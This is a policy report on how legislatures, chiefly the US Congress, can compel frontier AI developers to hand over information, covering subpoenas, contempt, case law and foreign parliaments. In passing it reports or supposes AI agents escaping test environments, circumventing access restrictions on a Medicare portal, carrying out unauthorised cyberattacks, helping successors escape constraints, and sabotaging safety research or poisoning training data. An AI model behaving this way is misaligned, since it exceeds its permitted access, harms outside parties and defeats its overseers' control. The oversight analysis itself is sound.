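# Legislative Oversight of Frontier AI Developers: Powers, Information and Regulatory Certainty

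## What is legislative oversight, and why does it reach AI developers?

In legislative oversight, a legislature gathers and uses information about how laws, agencies or companies are working, including the facts it needs to decide on new laws. Members and their staff write letters, hold hearings, ask for documents and, where they have the power, issue subpoenas, which are formal orders to testify or hand over documents. Most of this work concerns government itself. In the United States, the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946 required committees to keep "continuous watchfulness" over how agencies carry out the law. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) still defines oversight by its federal targets, but adds that the manual's lessons generally apply to private companies too. Committees of the English Parliament were already investigating private parties,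 as well as the king's ministers, by the early 17th century.

The private companies at issue here are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models that learn from broad data and adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The word "could" matters because many of the precautions they proposed have to start before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. They acknowledged that the definition was too imprecise for regulatory use and suggested starting with models trained with a very large amount of computing power. Laws now mostly take a similar approach, sometimes adding a revenue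 threshold.

A legislature investigates, publishes what it finds and changes the law, but it does not license models or fine a company for breaking the rules. Regulators can license and inspect products and fine their makers, while prosecutors bring charges and courts decide them. The US Supreme Court wrote in *Watkins v. United States* (1957) that Congress is not "a law enforcement or trial agency", and it reaffirmed this limit in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020).

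In practice the line leaves committees a lot of room. After the Teapot Dome scandal of the 1920s, a Senate committee investigated why the Attorney General had failed to prosecute certain people, and it demanded testimony from his brother, a private citizen. A district court blocked the demand on the ground that the senators were really putting the Attorney General on trial. In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed: the subject was how the Justice Department was doing its job, and Congress could legislate on that. By the same logic a committee can ask whether a developer kept its own safety promises, since Congress could pass a law about such promises. It just can't end the hearing with a fine. California divides the work in the same way under SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI: the legislature wrote the duties, and the attorney general pursues civil penalties,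 according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*

### Asking the company, asking the agency

A legislature can question a developer directly. House Democrats did this in August 2026, when they sent OpenAI 23 questions with a two-week deadline. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one question was whether a model had left instructions to help the next model escape its constraints.

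The other route goes through the agency that supervises the company. The legislature asks what the agency knew, when it knew it, and what it did. Members often take both routes on the same day. At the end of November 2026, Representative Greg Casar and 36 colleagues objected to a Google plan to cut off its search engine for schools that disable AI for students. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists two letters they sent. They demanded information about student data and safeguards from Google's chief executive, and they asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to open an investigation. Those agencies can do so under competition and privacy law, but Casar cannot.

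SB 53 links the two routes. Suppose a large developer loses control of a model, someone gets hurt, and the immediate danger then passes. The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services (a continuing threat to life would shorten the deadline). The report has to give the date, the nature of the incident and whether a frontier model was involved. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the office or the attorney general may then share the report with the Legislature. A legislator can then ask the developer why it lost control, and ask the office what it did with the report.

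Information can be lost at two points, because the developer first judges whether an event is reportable, and the office then decides whether to pass the report on, which it is allowed but not required to do. A committee that talks only to the office won't hear about incidents the developer chose not to report, while one that talks only to the developer won't learn whether the office read the reports it received.

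### What the facts are for

The Congressional Research Service lists about ten purposes of oversight. For AI developers, most of them amount to informing new law, checking the executive or informing the public. Evidence that serves one of these purposes can be nearly useless for another.

To write a law, legislators need to know how an industry generally works and where the present rules fail, but they don't need to prove that anyone is guilty. Evidence from several companies is more useful than a complete file on one, since the law will bind all of them and a single bad incident may be a poor guide to what usually goes wrong. Chatbots are the clearest case so far of inquiries leading to proposed laws. Senate and House committees held hearings on the harm chatbots might do to children, and senators of both parties wrote to the companies. MoFo Tech's *AI Trends for 2026*, a law-firm briefing,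 credits these inquiries with prompting bills to restrict children's access and to let victims sue developers. California wrote a version of this purpose into SB 53, which, according to an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature, requires the state's Department of Technology to advise legislators, from 2027, on redefining which companies and models the law should cover.

Checking the executive takes different evidence, namely dated records of what an agency received, what the law required of it, and what it did. Company documents are useful here mainly as a second copy to compare with the agency's file. The dispute over advanced AI chips reaching China shows how the two targets of oversight, companies and the executive, get confused. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a scandal that month around the chief executive of the chipmaker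 Nvidia led members of both parties to criticise how the administration had policed chip sales. Testimony from Nvidia can show where chips went, but legislators would need to look in the government's own records to judge whether it had good reasons to let them go.

The third purpose is to inform the public, and Woodrow Wilson wrote in 1885 that this "informing function" should rank above even Congress's legislative one. Evidence for this purpose has to be publishable and clear to people without technical training. This purpose also has the weakest legal basis of the three. In *Watkins*, the Supreme Court recognised that the public is entitled to know how its government works, but denied Congress any power to "expose for the sake of exposure" in private affairs. So a committee that wants to publicise a developer's conduct does better to tie the inquiry to a possible law.

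The purposes can also conflict. SB 53 incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, which presumably makes developers more willing to report candidly. A legislator who receives such a report can use it to draft a bill or to question the Office of Emergency Services. The public gets anonymised annual reports, which the office must begin issuing by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Voters may not be able to learn from those reports which company had an incident.

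### Police patrols and fire alarms

Legislators have little time, so they have to choose what to look at. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) gives the standard account of how they choose. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress inspects a sample of agency activity on its own initiative, as in the annual hearings on agency budgets, to find violations and deter them. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine what an agency has done, complain about it and seek a remedy. Congress then responds to the complaints. For example, after journalists and an inspector general reported in 2014 on long waits for care at veterans' hospitals and the deaths of veterans on the waiting lists, Congress investigated and passed a law.

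Police-patrol oversight takes a lot of effort, much of it spent on agencies that turn out to be doing nothing wrong. According to a summary in MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, it involves reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, making field observations and holding hearings. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that a Congress that rarely patrols may not be neglecting its duty, because it has arranged for other people to watch the agencies.

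Their theory was about agencies, so it needs some care when applied to AI companies. SB 53 contains some of both methods. For patrols, the California Legislature required large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. The alarms include incident reports, protections for employees who report safety violations, and a channel for members of the public to report incidents, which is also described in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

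But fire-alarm oversight works only if someone close to the problem can notice it. Veterans and their families knew that they were waiting for care. If a model misbehaves inside a developer's own systems, the public has no way to notice, and only the company, its staff or any outside victim can raise the alarm. That makes alarms a weaker substitute for patrols here than they were for hospitals. Under SB 53, an agency does the patrolling, and it works from summaries that the developers wrote, so a legislature that relies on these patrols is two steps removed from the models.

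### The case for going to the developer

In *McGrain*, the Supreme Court gave the basic reason for questioning private parties. A legislature cannot legislate wisely without information about the conditions it wants to change, and when it lacks that information it has to turn to "others who do possess it". For frontier AI, those others are mostly the developers, who hold the test results for unreleased models, the logs of what those models did, and the records of who checked the work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of things outsiders ought to know. Some are quite ordinary, such as the share of changes to the developer's training systems that a human expert reviews, and whether models typically run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days. An outsider can't work out either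 figure by using the public product.

The second reason is timing. Internal deployment means a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it more strictly, as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Charnock and colleagues object that this definition excludes a model from the day of its public release, even if the company still uses it to write training code or test its successors. They prefer to ask whether the model is used for "privileged tasks", meaning work that materially shapes the company's AI research or infrastructure. The choice matters to a legislature because a company asked about models "used only internally" could leave out a publicly released model, even if that model does most of the internal work.

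A model that no customer has used could still be dangerous, because it may have access that no customer would get. Charnock and colleagues describe how a misaligned or compromised model with such access could manipulate safety research, insert exploitable flaws into code or poison the training data of the next model. It could also target the model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. Stix and colleagues worry that companies will keep their best systems in-house for competitive reasons, possibly for as long as those systems are in use, so that rules triggered by public release would never apply.

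Much of this was speculative when Stix and colleagues wrote it, as they acknowledged. They found no public evidence either way on whether companies guarded internal systems less carefully. The premise now looks much better supported. Anthropic has disclosed that its staff widely used its Mythos model internally during the later stages of its development, and frontier models have since carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, as AP reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). This evidence falls well short of confirming the worst scenarios, but it does mean that a legislature that waits for public release will get to some problems late.

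### The case for leaving it to experts

Someone could accept all of this and still think that legislators are the wrong people to scrutinise developers. Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, wanted developers to report to regulators, and they considered a supervisory authority with power to punish violations and a licensing system for frontier models. Technical standards need frequent revision, and somebody has to be able to tell a good safety test from a bad one. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein, of the evaluation organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Legislators would probably not have found them through a hearing.

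Legislative oversight may also be used for political ends. Control of both chambers of Congress, and with it the subpoena power, passes to the Democrats on 3 January 2027. When a social media user suggested "televised trials" of technology executives after the November elections, Senator Ed Markey replied that Democrats would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas we’ll be printing". Courts will do little to restrain politically motivated subpoenas, because they generally decline to examine a committee's motives. Someone who wants steady, routine supervision of a dangerous technology could reasonably prefer an agency to a congressional committee.

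*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals from members of Congress, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. MONITOR would go furthest by requiring approval before a developer releases any advanced model.

This seems right about testing and licensing, but it is a much weaker argument against questioning developers, partly because an agency of this kind needs a law, and Congress needs evidence to write one. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* reviewed the powers the executive already had and concluded that a robust national system for tracking and licensing models would almost certainly need new legislation.

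Someone then has to oversee the agency. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether legislators who delegate decisions to experts give up control of those decisions. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes one camp that assumes officials will use their expertise to mislead legislators, and another that assumes oversight is enough to control them. Neither assumption is safe for AI. Under a 2023 executive order, since revoked, the Commerce Department began requiring developers to report safety test results. When the Institute for Law & AI wrote its memo, the department had published no further details of the requirement. A committee could have asked the department for them, but to check that the answer was complete, it would have had to ask the developers too.

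## What can the US Congress compel a private AI company to hand over?

Congress can compel a private company to hand over almost any existing record that bears on a possible law. For an AI developer, that includes test results, internal messages and logs of what its models did. Only a committee or a full chamber can do this, and a company willing to fight can hold out for about a year. But committees do most of their investigating informally, according to the Congressional Research Service, through staff contacts and voluntary answers to requests for documents and briefings.

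### From a letter to a subpoena

Any member of Congress can write to a company, but the company can legally ignore the letter. When House members asked OpenAI for incident logs by 24 August 2026, the company sent only some of them, a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). A letter from a committee or subcommittee chair is more serious because a subpoena may follow. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican subcommittee chair, opened his inquiry into OpenAI with such a letter on 9 September 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*.

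A committee may then ask for a briefing, in which company staff explain something in private to members or their aides. A briefing is a good way to learn how a system works but poor evidence, because the company usually picks the speaker and there may be no transcript.

In a transcribed interview, members or committee staff question a witness, usually in private, and keep a written record. The witness comes voluntarily and usually takes no oath, but lying is still a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both. A deposition is similar, except that the witness testifies under oath and the committee can compel attendance. The 2025–2026 House gave this power to the chairs of nearly all its standing committees, but only for that Congress, so the new House has to renew it in January 2027. In the Senate, only some committees have it, including Commerce and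 Homeland Security.

Depositions suit technical inquiries well. House committee lawyers can take one without any member present, and the majority and minority get equal time. The House Oversight Committee bars lawyers who represent anyone other than the witness. An engineer with a personal lawyer could therefore describe an incident without the employer's lawyers in the room.

Hearings are usually public, and the chair decides whether to hold one. Taking testimony requires only two members in a House committee and one in most Senate committees. Witnesses have no right to cross-examine anyone or present their own evidence, and in the House their lawyers may only advise them on their constitutional rights. A hearing can get a chief executive to make a public commitment, but five-minute rounds of questions are poorly suited to examining technical records such as log files.

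If requests fail, the committee can issue a subpoena. Standing committees and subcommittees in both chambers have this power. Most House chairs can use it alone, usually after notifying or consulting the ranking member (the senior minority-party member). In the Senate, only the chairs of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations can issue a subpoena without the ranking member's consent. So the minority can often delay a subpoena in the Senate that it could not delay in the House.

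### Why the minority can only ask

Members of the minority party cannot convene a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena, as The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* points out. House Democrats who wanted AI executives to testify in August 2026 therefore had to ask the Republican Speaker. The Constitution gives investigative power to each chamber as a whole. Each chamber has delegated it to committees, which the majority controls.

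The exception is a committee vote in which some majority members side with the minority. Minority senators can also hold up bills with extended debate and may agree to stop if a request they care about is granted. This gives them some bargaining power over colleagues who need to pass a bill, but probably less over a company, unless the company badly wants a bill that the senators can delay.

### The law behind a subpoena

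In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Teapot Dome case, the Supreme Court allowed Congress to compel information because "mere requests" often fail and volunteered information is not always accurate or complete. The subject must be one on which Congress could legislate, a condition lawyers call a valid legislative purpose. AI easily meets this condition, since members have already introduced bills on it. A committee doesn't need a bill in mind, because the Court accepted in *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975) that investigators go up "blind alleys" and need no predictable result.

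If a witness objects that a question is irrelevant to a congressional committee's inquiry, *Watkins v. United States* (1957) requires the committee to state the subject of the inquiry and explain how the question relates to it. John Watkins, a union organiser, refused to tell a House committee which of his past associates had been Communists, and a court convicted him of contempt. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the committee had never made its subject clear enough for him to judge whether the questions were pertinent.

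Two years later, in *Barenblatt v. United States* (1959), the Court upheld the conviction of a college teacher who had refused to answer similar questions. It said that Congress's power to investigate extends as far as its power to legislate and spend, and it declined to examine the committee's motives. Together, the two cases require a committee to explain its inquiry, but they leave a witness few grounds to object once it has done so.

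*Eastland* also established that a company usually can't challenge a congressional subpoena in court right away. A Senate subcommittee had subpoenaed an anti-war group's bank records, and the group sued to stop it. The Court refused to interfere because the Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative work. The recipient of a subpoena generally has to refuse to comply, risk contempt, and raise its objections when someone tries to enforce the order. Courts are more willing to hear an early challenge if a third party holds the records. For example, if a committee subpoenaed a developer's test results from an outside evaluator, the developer could sue the evaluator to stop it from complying, as long as it didn't sue the members of Congress.

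In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), House committees sought President Trump's financial records from his banks and accountants, and the Supreme Court told the lower courts to apply a stricter test. Judges should consider whether Congress needs to involve the president, given other possible sources, and whether the subpoena is broader than reasonably necessary. They should also consider the evidence for the legislative purpose and the burden on the president.

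The Congressional Research Service reads the *Mazars* test as tailored to presidents' records and finds no sign that the majority meant to change the rules for ordinary investigations. The Court based the test on the separation of powers. Congress and the president are political rivals with a continuing relationship, and each has incentives to use legal demands to weaken the other. A developer's lawyers could invoke the test to argue, for instance, that a committee should get its information from the victims of an incident instead, but the Court's reasons don't fit a company, which is not a branch of government. Two other principles in *Mazars* do apply to companies, namely that Congress may not use subpoenas for law enforcement and that recipients keep their constitutional rights.

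Companies may do better by challenging a committee's procedure than its purpose. In *United States v. Rumely* (1953), the Supreme Court sided with a witness because the House had authorised the committee to investigate lobbying of Congress, and he had only tried to influence the public. In *Yellin v. United States* (1963), it overturned a conviction because the committee had ignored its own rule on when to question witnesses in private. Such mistakes are easy to avoid, and a committee that expects resistance should check its jurisdiction and rules before it sends a demand.

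### Three kinds of contempt

Contempt is both the offence of defying a legislature's valid order and the procedure for dealing with that offence. *Congress's Contempt Power and the Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas* (Garvey and Dolan, 2012) distinguishes three kinds of contempt by their aims. Inherent contempt is meant to coerce the witness, criminal contempt to punish, and civil contempt to remove the obstruction.

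| | Criminal | Civil | Inherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts after the committee | The chamber normally votes, then the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute | The chamber authorises a lawsuit, then a federal court rules | The chamber arrests and tries the witness itself |
| Result for the witness | A fine and up to a year in prison | An order to comply, with contempt of court for defiance | Detention until the witness complies, but not past the end of that Congress |
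| House | The Speaker certifies the case to a US attorney | No specific statute; a House vote or a leadership panel can authorise the suit | Available, but unused since the 1930s |
| Senate | The President of the Senate certifies it | A 1978 statute covers such suits; the Senate passes a resolution | Available, but unused since the 1930s |

Congress does not control prosecutions for criminal contempt. The 1857 statute makes it the US attorney's "duty" to take the case to a grand jury, but the Justice Department claims discretion over whether to do so. A committee that wants to punish an AI company therefore needs the administration to prosecute, even if the other party runs it. The department's best-known refusals to prosecute have involved executive officials, so it's hard to say how it would treat a company. Even a conviction might not produce the documents. The threat of contempt tends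 to be more useful. In one 1990s investigation, the White House handed over disputed papers on the day the House was due to vote on contempt.

Civil enforcement is better suited to getting logs. The Senate has the stronger legal basis for it, because a statute covers its disputes with private individuals, though not most of those with executive officials. The House has to rely on court precedents. When it sued to make Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, testify, the full federal appeals court in Washington held in 2020 that the House had standing. A smaller panel then ruled that the House lacked a legal basis for its claim. The full court set that ruling aside, and the parties settled in 2021, with McGahn agreeing to a transcribed interview. A company could again argue that the House lacks a legal basis to sue.

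Inherent contempt sounds the most frightening, because the chamber's Sergeant at Arms can arrest someone without help from a prosecutor or judge. It would also require the chamber to hold something like a trial, which critics have called unseemly and slow. Senator Sam Ervin used the threat with some success during the Watergate investigation, but a frontier developer's lawyers would probably doubt that the House would detain their client.

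Most private companies give in before any of this happens, because they cannot stand the publicity of a contempt proceeding, according to Inside Political Law (2016), a law-firm blog. This also explains why the case law is so thin, since courts have nothing to rule on when companies comply.

### What a company can refuse

A company can validly object that a demand is irrelevant, but the committee can usually overcome the objection by explaining how the material relates to its inquiry. Objecting that a demand is too broad is not much more effective. In *McPhaul v. United States* (1960), the Supreme Court accepted a demand for "all records, correspondence and memoranda" of an organisation on a specified subject, reasoning that a committee can't be expected to know in advance exactly which files exist.

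Developers will probably worry most about trade secrets. A log might reveal how a company trains its agents or detects misbehaviour, which competitors would like to know. But federal courts have held that a private party cannot withhold documents from Congress on the grounds that a law restricts their public disclosure, since giving them to a committee isn't the same as publishing them. Companies and agencies sometimes cite the Trade Secrets Act, but it restricts federal officers and employees, and the Congressional Research Service finds nothing in its history to suggest that Congress meant to cover itself. Secrecy is therefore a fairly good reason to negotiate over redactions or a private viewing, but not a legal ground for refusing. A company that wants to cooperate but fears breaking a confidentiality rule can ask for a "friendly subpoena", which gives it legal cover.

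It is less clear whether a company can withhold material under attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications with a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. The privilege comes from the common law, meaning law made by judges, and committees have long treated it as theirs to accept or reject. They weigh how much they need the material, whether they can get it elsewhere, whether a court would accept the claim, and how cooperative the witness has been. In *Mazars*, however, the Supreme Court remarked that recipients of subpoenas "have long been understood" to keep common-law privileges. That remark does not bind lower courts, and it may only describe what committees tend to do. A developer could still cite it when resisting a subpoena, which matters because companies often have lawyers run their investigations of serious incidents.

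The Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination belongs to individuals, so a company's employees can claim it but the company cannot. If a model broke into another company's computers during a test, the engineer in charge might reasonably fear prosecution and refuse to testify, even while denying any crime. The privilege is much narrower for documents. It doesn't cover the contents of a voluntarily written record, but it can cover the act of handing the record over if that would itself reveal to the committee that the record exists and who had it.

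If an individual refuses to testify, a committee can ask a court to order the testimony in exchange for immunity. The request needs the approval of a majority of the chamber or two-thirds of the full committee. The Attorney General must also get at least ten days' notice and can then ask for a further delay of twenty days. Prosecutors can't use the compelled testimony, or evidence they derive from it, against the witness, except in a case for perjury or contempt over that testimony. Immunity could make a later criminal case harder to bring, so a committee should be sure it needs this witness.

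When a witness objects on free speech grounds, courts weigh the witness's interests against the committee's need for the information. According to the Congressional Research Service, no witness has yet defeated a congressional subpoena or a contempt conviction at the Supreme Court on First Amendment grounds. The argument has had more success with members of Congress. In 1971 a House subcommittee sought unused footage from a CBS documentary about the Pentagon, and the network's president refused to provide it. The full committee voted 25–13 for contempt, but the House sent the matter back after members warned of a chilling effect on the press. A developer could make a similar argument about records of how it decides what its chatbot may say about politics, but the argument looks pretty weak for a log of an agent scanning someone's network.

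### The Backpage case

The Senate's dispute with Backpage.com is the best guide to what happens when a technology company refuses to give Congress information. Backpage ran classified advertisements, including an "adult" section, and the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations suspected that traffickers used it to sell minors for sex. Judge Tatel recounts the dispute in his 2017 appeals court opinion in *Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations v. Carl Ferrer*.

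The subcommittee began with a voluntary request, asking Backpage in April 2015 how it screened advertisements. The company sent its general counsel for an interview but did not answer the follow-up questions. On 7 July the subcommittee issued a subpoena. Backpage replied that the subpoena was too broad and violated the First Amendment, and an offer to narrow it did not resolve the dispute.

On 1 October the subcommittee withdrew that subpoena and sent a new one to Carl Ferrer, the chief executive, asking for eight categories of documents. Naming Ferrer instead of the company may have mattered, because the Senate's enforcement statute covers subpoenas to "any natural person", which excludes companies. Ferrer supplied a few documents and refused to search for more. After an extension he supplied a few others, and his lawyer said for the first time that he was withholding some as privileged.

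The Senate then voted 96–0 to authorise a lawsuit, according to a case summary from the legal research site Midpage. The commentary site Just Security dates the Senate's action to 17 March 2016. The subcommittee asked the court to enforce only three of its eight requests. On 5 August, in *Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations v. Ferrer*, Judge Collyer (2016) ordered Ferrer to comply within ten days. Ferrer appealed on 9 August and asked three courts in turn to put the order on hold, according to Bean (2020) in *Backpage.com Case Key Excerpts from 2017 Appeals Court Opinion*.

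The Supreme Court turned Ferrer down on 13 September, and he produced about 110,000 pages the same day. He also made his first claim of attorney-client privilege in the district court, which rejected it as too late. The appeals court let him withhold those documents while it considered the matter. He delivered the rest of the unprivileged material in late November. On 10 January 2017 the subcommittee held its last hearing, published its report and closed the investigation.

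Ferrer still wanted the appeals court to make the Senate return or destroy what he had given it. On 16 May 2017 three judges unanimously refused. Tatel wrote that a court might order a federal agency to return documents, but cannot order a congressional committee to return documents it is using for legislative work. He cited a 1995 case in which a tobacco company failed to recover papers that a paralegal had stolen and a House subcommittee had obtained.

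Since the court could no longer give Ferrer anything he wanted, it dismissed the case as moot. It also vacated the district court's rulings, so they are no longer binding. Inside Political Law (2017) noted that this erased what might have become a rare precedent on attorney-client privilege before Congress.

The Senate got most of what it asked for, but more than eleven months passed between the subpoena to Ferrer and the first large batch of documents. It took that long even though the Senate was unanimous and every court refused to block the unprivileged documents. The case also leaves companies with an awkward choice between obeying an order and preserving their objection to it. Ferrer lost his appeal partly because he had obeyed. Tatel explained that a witness who wants to keep an objection alive has to keep refusing and be held in contempt. A witness in a 1981 case did this and got a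 full hearing on appeal, but lost.

### A subpoena for agent logs

Suppose that in February 2027 a developer's AI agents break out of an internal test and get into another company's network. The House Energy and Commerce Committee wants the agents' logs, which record the commands they ran, the systems they contacted and the messages they sent each other.

The committee should first write down its purpose. It might say that it is considering a law on how developers isolate dangerous tests, and that it needs to know how the agents got out, when staff noticed and why nobody stopped them. It should not say that it wants to find out whether the developer committed a crime. The committee clearly has jurisdiction, because House rules assign it interstate commerce. The chair should still cite that rule, and should consult the ranking member as the committee's rules require.

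A subpoena for "all agent logs since 2024" might survive in court, given *McPhaul*, but it would give the committee far more material than its staff could read and give the developer an excuse for delay. A better subpoena would name the test and a two-week period. It would cover records of everything the agents did outside the test environment, the monitoring system's alerts, and staff messages about whether to continue. It could leave out the model weights and unrelated customer data, which the committee doesn't need.

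The developer will probably offer a briefing and a written summary. The committee can accept both, but it still needs the logs to check the company's account. A reasonable deal might let committee staff and an outside expert read the full logs at the developer's office and take copies of the important parts. The developer could black out passwords, personal data and working attack code. In return, it would deliver the material in batches on fixed dates, with a list of everything it withheld and why.

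Suppose the deal breaks down because the developer withholds the agents' written reasoning as a trade secret, and also withholds staff messages that its lawyers collected for an internal investigation. The trade secret objection has little legal force. The objection to producing the messages is mostly wrong too, since messages between engineers don't become privileged when a lawyer later collects them. The developer has a stronger claim to withhold the lawyers' own analysis, which the committee could give up without losing much. The chair would reject the other objections in writing, explain why the records are pertinent and set a final deadline. If the developer still refused, the committee could recommend criminal contempt to the House or seek authority for a civil suit.

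If the subpoena went out on 1 April 2027 and the dispute moved at the speed of the Backpage case, the first large batch of documents would arrive in mid-March 2028. The House might take longer, because the developer could argue that the House has no right to sue. The documents might also arrive much sooner if the developer cared more about its reputation than Backpage did, which seems likely. A House subpoena lapses when the Congress that issued it ends, in this case in January 2029, whereas the Senate treats itself as a continuing body.

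A year-old log can still help legislators write a law, but it is much less useful for preventing the next incident because the developer may have replaced the model by then. The committee should therefore ask the hacked company for its records on the first day. That company has logs of the intrusion and probably little reason to protect the developer, so it could show within weeks what the agents did on its network. To learn why the developer's staff let the test continue, the committee would still need the developer's messages or an engineer willing to be deposed.

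## What can other parliaments and state legislatures compel?

Most other legislatures can order people to testify and produce documents, much as Congress can. But most of the executives and records they want are in the United States, where a foreign parliament's order has no force. In autumn 2026 the British and Australian parliaments got company witnesses by inviting them. New York City Council subpoenaed one company, which testified only after the council threatened to go to court.

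### The powers on paper

| Legislature | Can it order testimony and documents? | What can follow a refusal | People and records elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK House of Commons | Yes | A finding of contempt and a reprimand; no fine since 1666, no prison since 1880 | No enforcement until the person enters the UK |
| Australian Parliament | Yes | Up to six months in prison, or a fine of up to A$5,000 for a person and A$25,000 for a company | No enforcement until the person enters Australia |
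| Canadian House of Commons | Yes | A reprimand before the House, or prison until the session ends | No enforcement until the person enters Canada |
| European Parliament | Not from private companies | No legal penalty; it can withdraw lobbyists' passes | It can only invite |
| US state legislatures | Usually | Varies; in California, refusal is a misdemeanour | Hard to enforce outside the state, unless the company has a presence there |
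| New York City Council | Yes, on city matters | A state judge can order compliance and punish defiance | The same limit as for states |

In the UK, Standing Order No. 152 of the House of Commons gives departmental select committees the power "to send for persons, papers and records". A committee cannot punish someone who refuses. It reports the refusal to the whole House, which can declare a contempt but has few means of punishing it. Dominic Cummings, who had run the Vote Leave campaign, refused to appear before a committee in 2018. The House admonished him in April 2019, and he became the Prime Minister's chief adviser three months later. In 2021 the Commons Committee of Privileges proposed making it a crime to ignore a summons.

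A summons can still work on people who care about their reputation and are in the country. In July 2011, a committee summoned Rupert and James Murdoch over phone hacking at their newspapers, and both agreed the same day to appear.

Australia's Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 specifies penalties, so a witness there faces a more definite threat. However, the maximum fine for a company is A$25,000, which is trivial for a large AI developer. OpenAI has been spending more than US$500,000 (A$717,000) a day on a search for past misbehaviour by its agents, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. The maximum fine would pay for about 50 minutes of that search. The prison term would worry an individual manager more, although the federal parliament has jailed people for contempt only once, in 1955.

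Canadian committees get their power from Standing Order 108 and, like British ones, have to ask the House to punish a refusal. The House jailed a businessman in 1913 for refusing to answer a committee's questions. The next private citizen it summoned for a reprimand, in April 2024, was a contractor who had worked on a government travel app.

The European Parliament has the least power over companies of these bodies. Article 226 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets it set up a temporary committee of inquiry, but only to investigate breaches or bad administration of EU law. The committee can only request evidence from private parties. In February 2024 the Parliament withdrew the passes of Amazon's lobbyists because the company had declined to attend hearings on conditions in its warehouses. Members who wanted documents from an AI developer would have to rely on the European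 Commission, which has legal powers to demand them.

American states vary, but California is unusually well placed because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. A subpoena from its legislature would avoid the problems of distance that a British one faces.

### When the witness or the server is abroad

During its 2018 inquiry into disinformation, the Commons' Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee asked Mark Zuckerberg several times to give evidence. He sent other Facebook executives. The committee said it would issue a formal summons the next time he entered the UK, which he could avoid by staying away. A Canadian committee took a similar approach in 2019, with an open-ended summons for Zuckerberg and his deputy, Sheryl Sandberg.

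A legislature's power to obtain records depends less on where the server is than on whether someone within the legislature's reach can open the files. A committee could order the head of a developer's London office to produce test logs stored in Oregon. If that person had access to the logs, refusing would be a contempt. If only the American parent company had access, the order would probably fail. Developers can therefore limit what a committee can obtain by restricting which files their local staff can open.

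The Six4Three case shows that a parliament's ability to obtain documents can depend on one person's travel plans. Six4Three, a small American software company, had sued Facebook in California after losing access to data about users' friends. Through the lawsuit it had obtained internal Facebook emails, which the judge had sealed. The Commons committee wanted the emails but couldn't get them from Facebook.

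In November 2018, Ted Kramer, Six4Three's founder, came to London on business. The committee ordered him to hand over the papers, and the Commons' Serjeant at Arms went to his hotel with a final warning and a two-hour deadline. When Kramer missed it, officials escorted him to Parliament and told him he risked a fine or imprisonment. He copied files from his laptop onto a USB stick and gave it to the committee.

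On 5 December the committee published about 250 pages, which it argued showed that Facebook had let favoured companies keep access to data about users' friends after cutting off others. Facebook complained that the selection was misleading. The California court's seal bound Kramer but not Parliament, and the judge ordered him to surrender his laptop for examination.

The committee used a seemingly weak power to get, within weeks, documents that Facebook had refused to supply. They came from someone who was not its target, and Zuckerberg never appeared. The committee was lucky, and a developer's lawyers would now tell any employee with sensitive files to leave them at home before a trip to London. The method might work better on former employees, outside evaluators or companies whose systems an AI agent has broken into, since some of them are in the UK anyway.

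### Australia and the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to the government's account in Arab48's *ألتمان وأمودي أمام تحقيق أسترالي بشأن اختراقات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), the agent was doing an internal research task on public data about drug spending when it ran into repeated access restrictions and found ways around them. By late September investigators had found no evidence that it reached personal or medical records.

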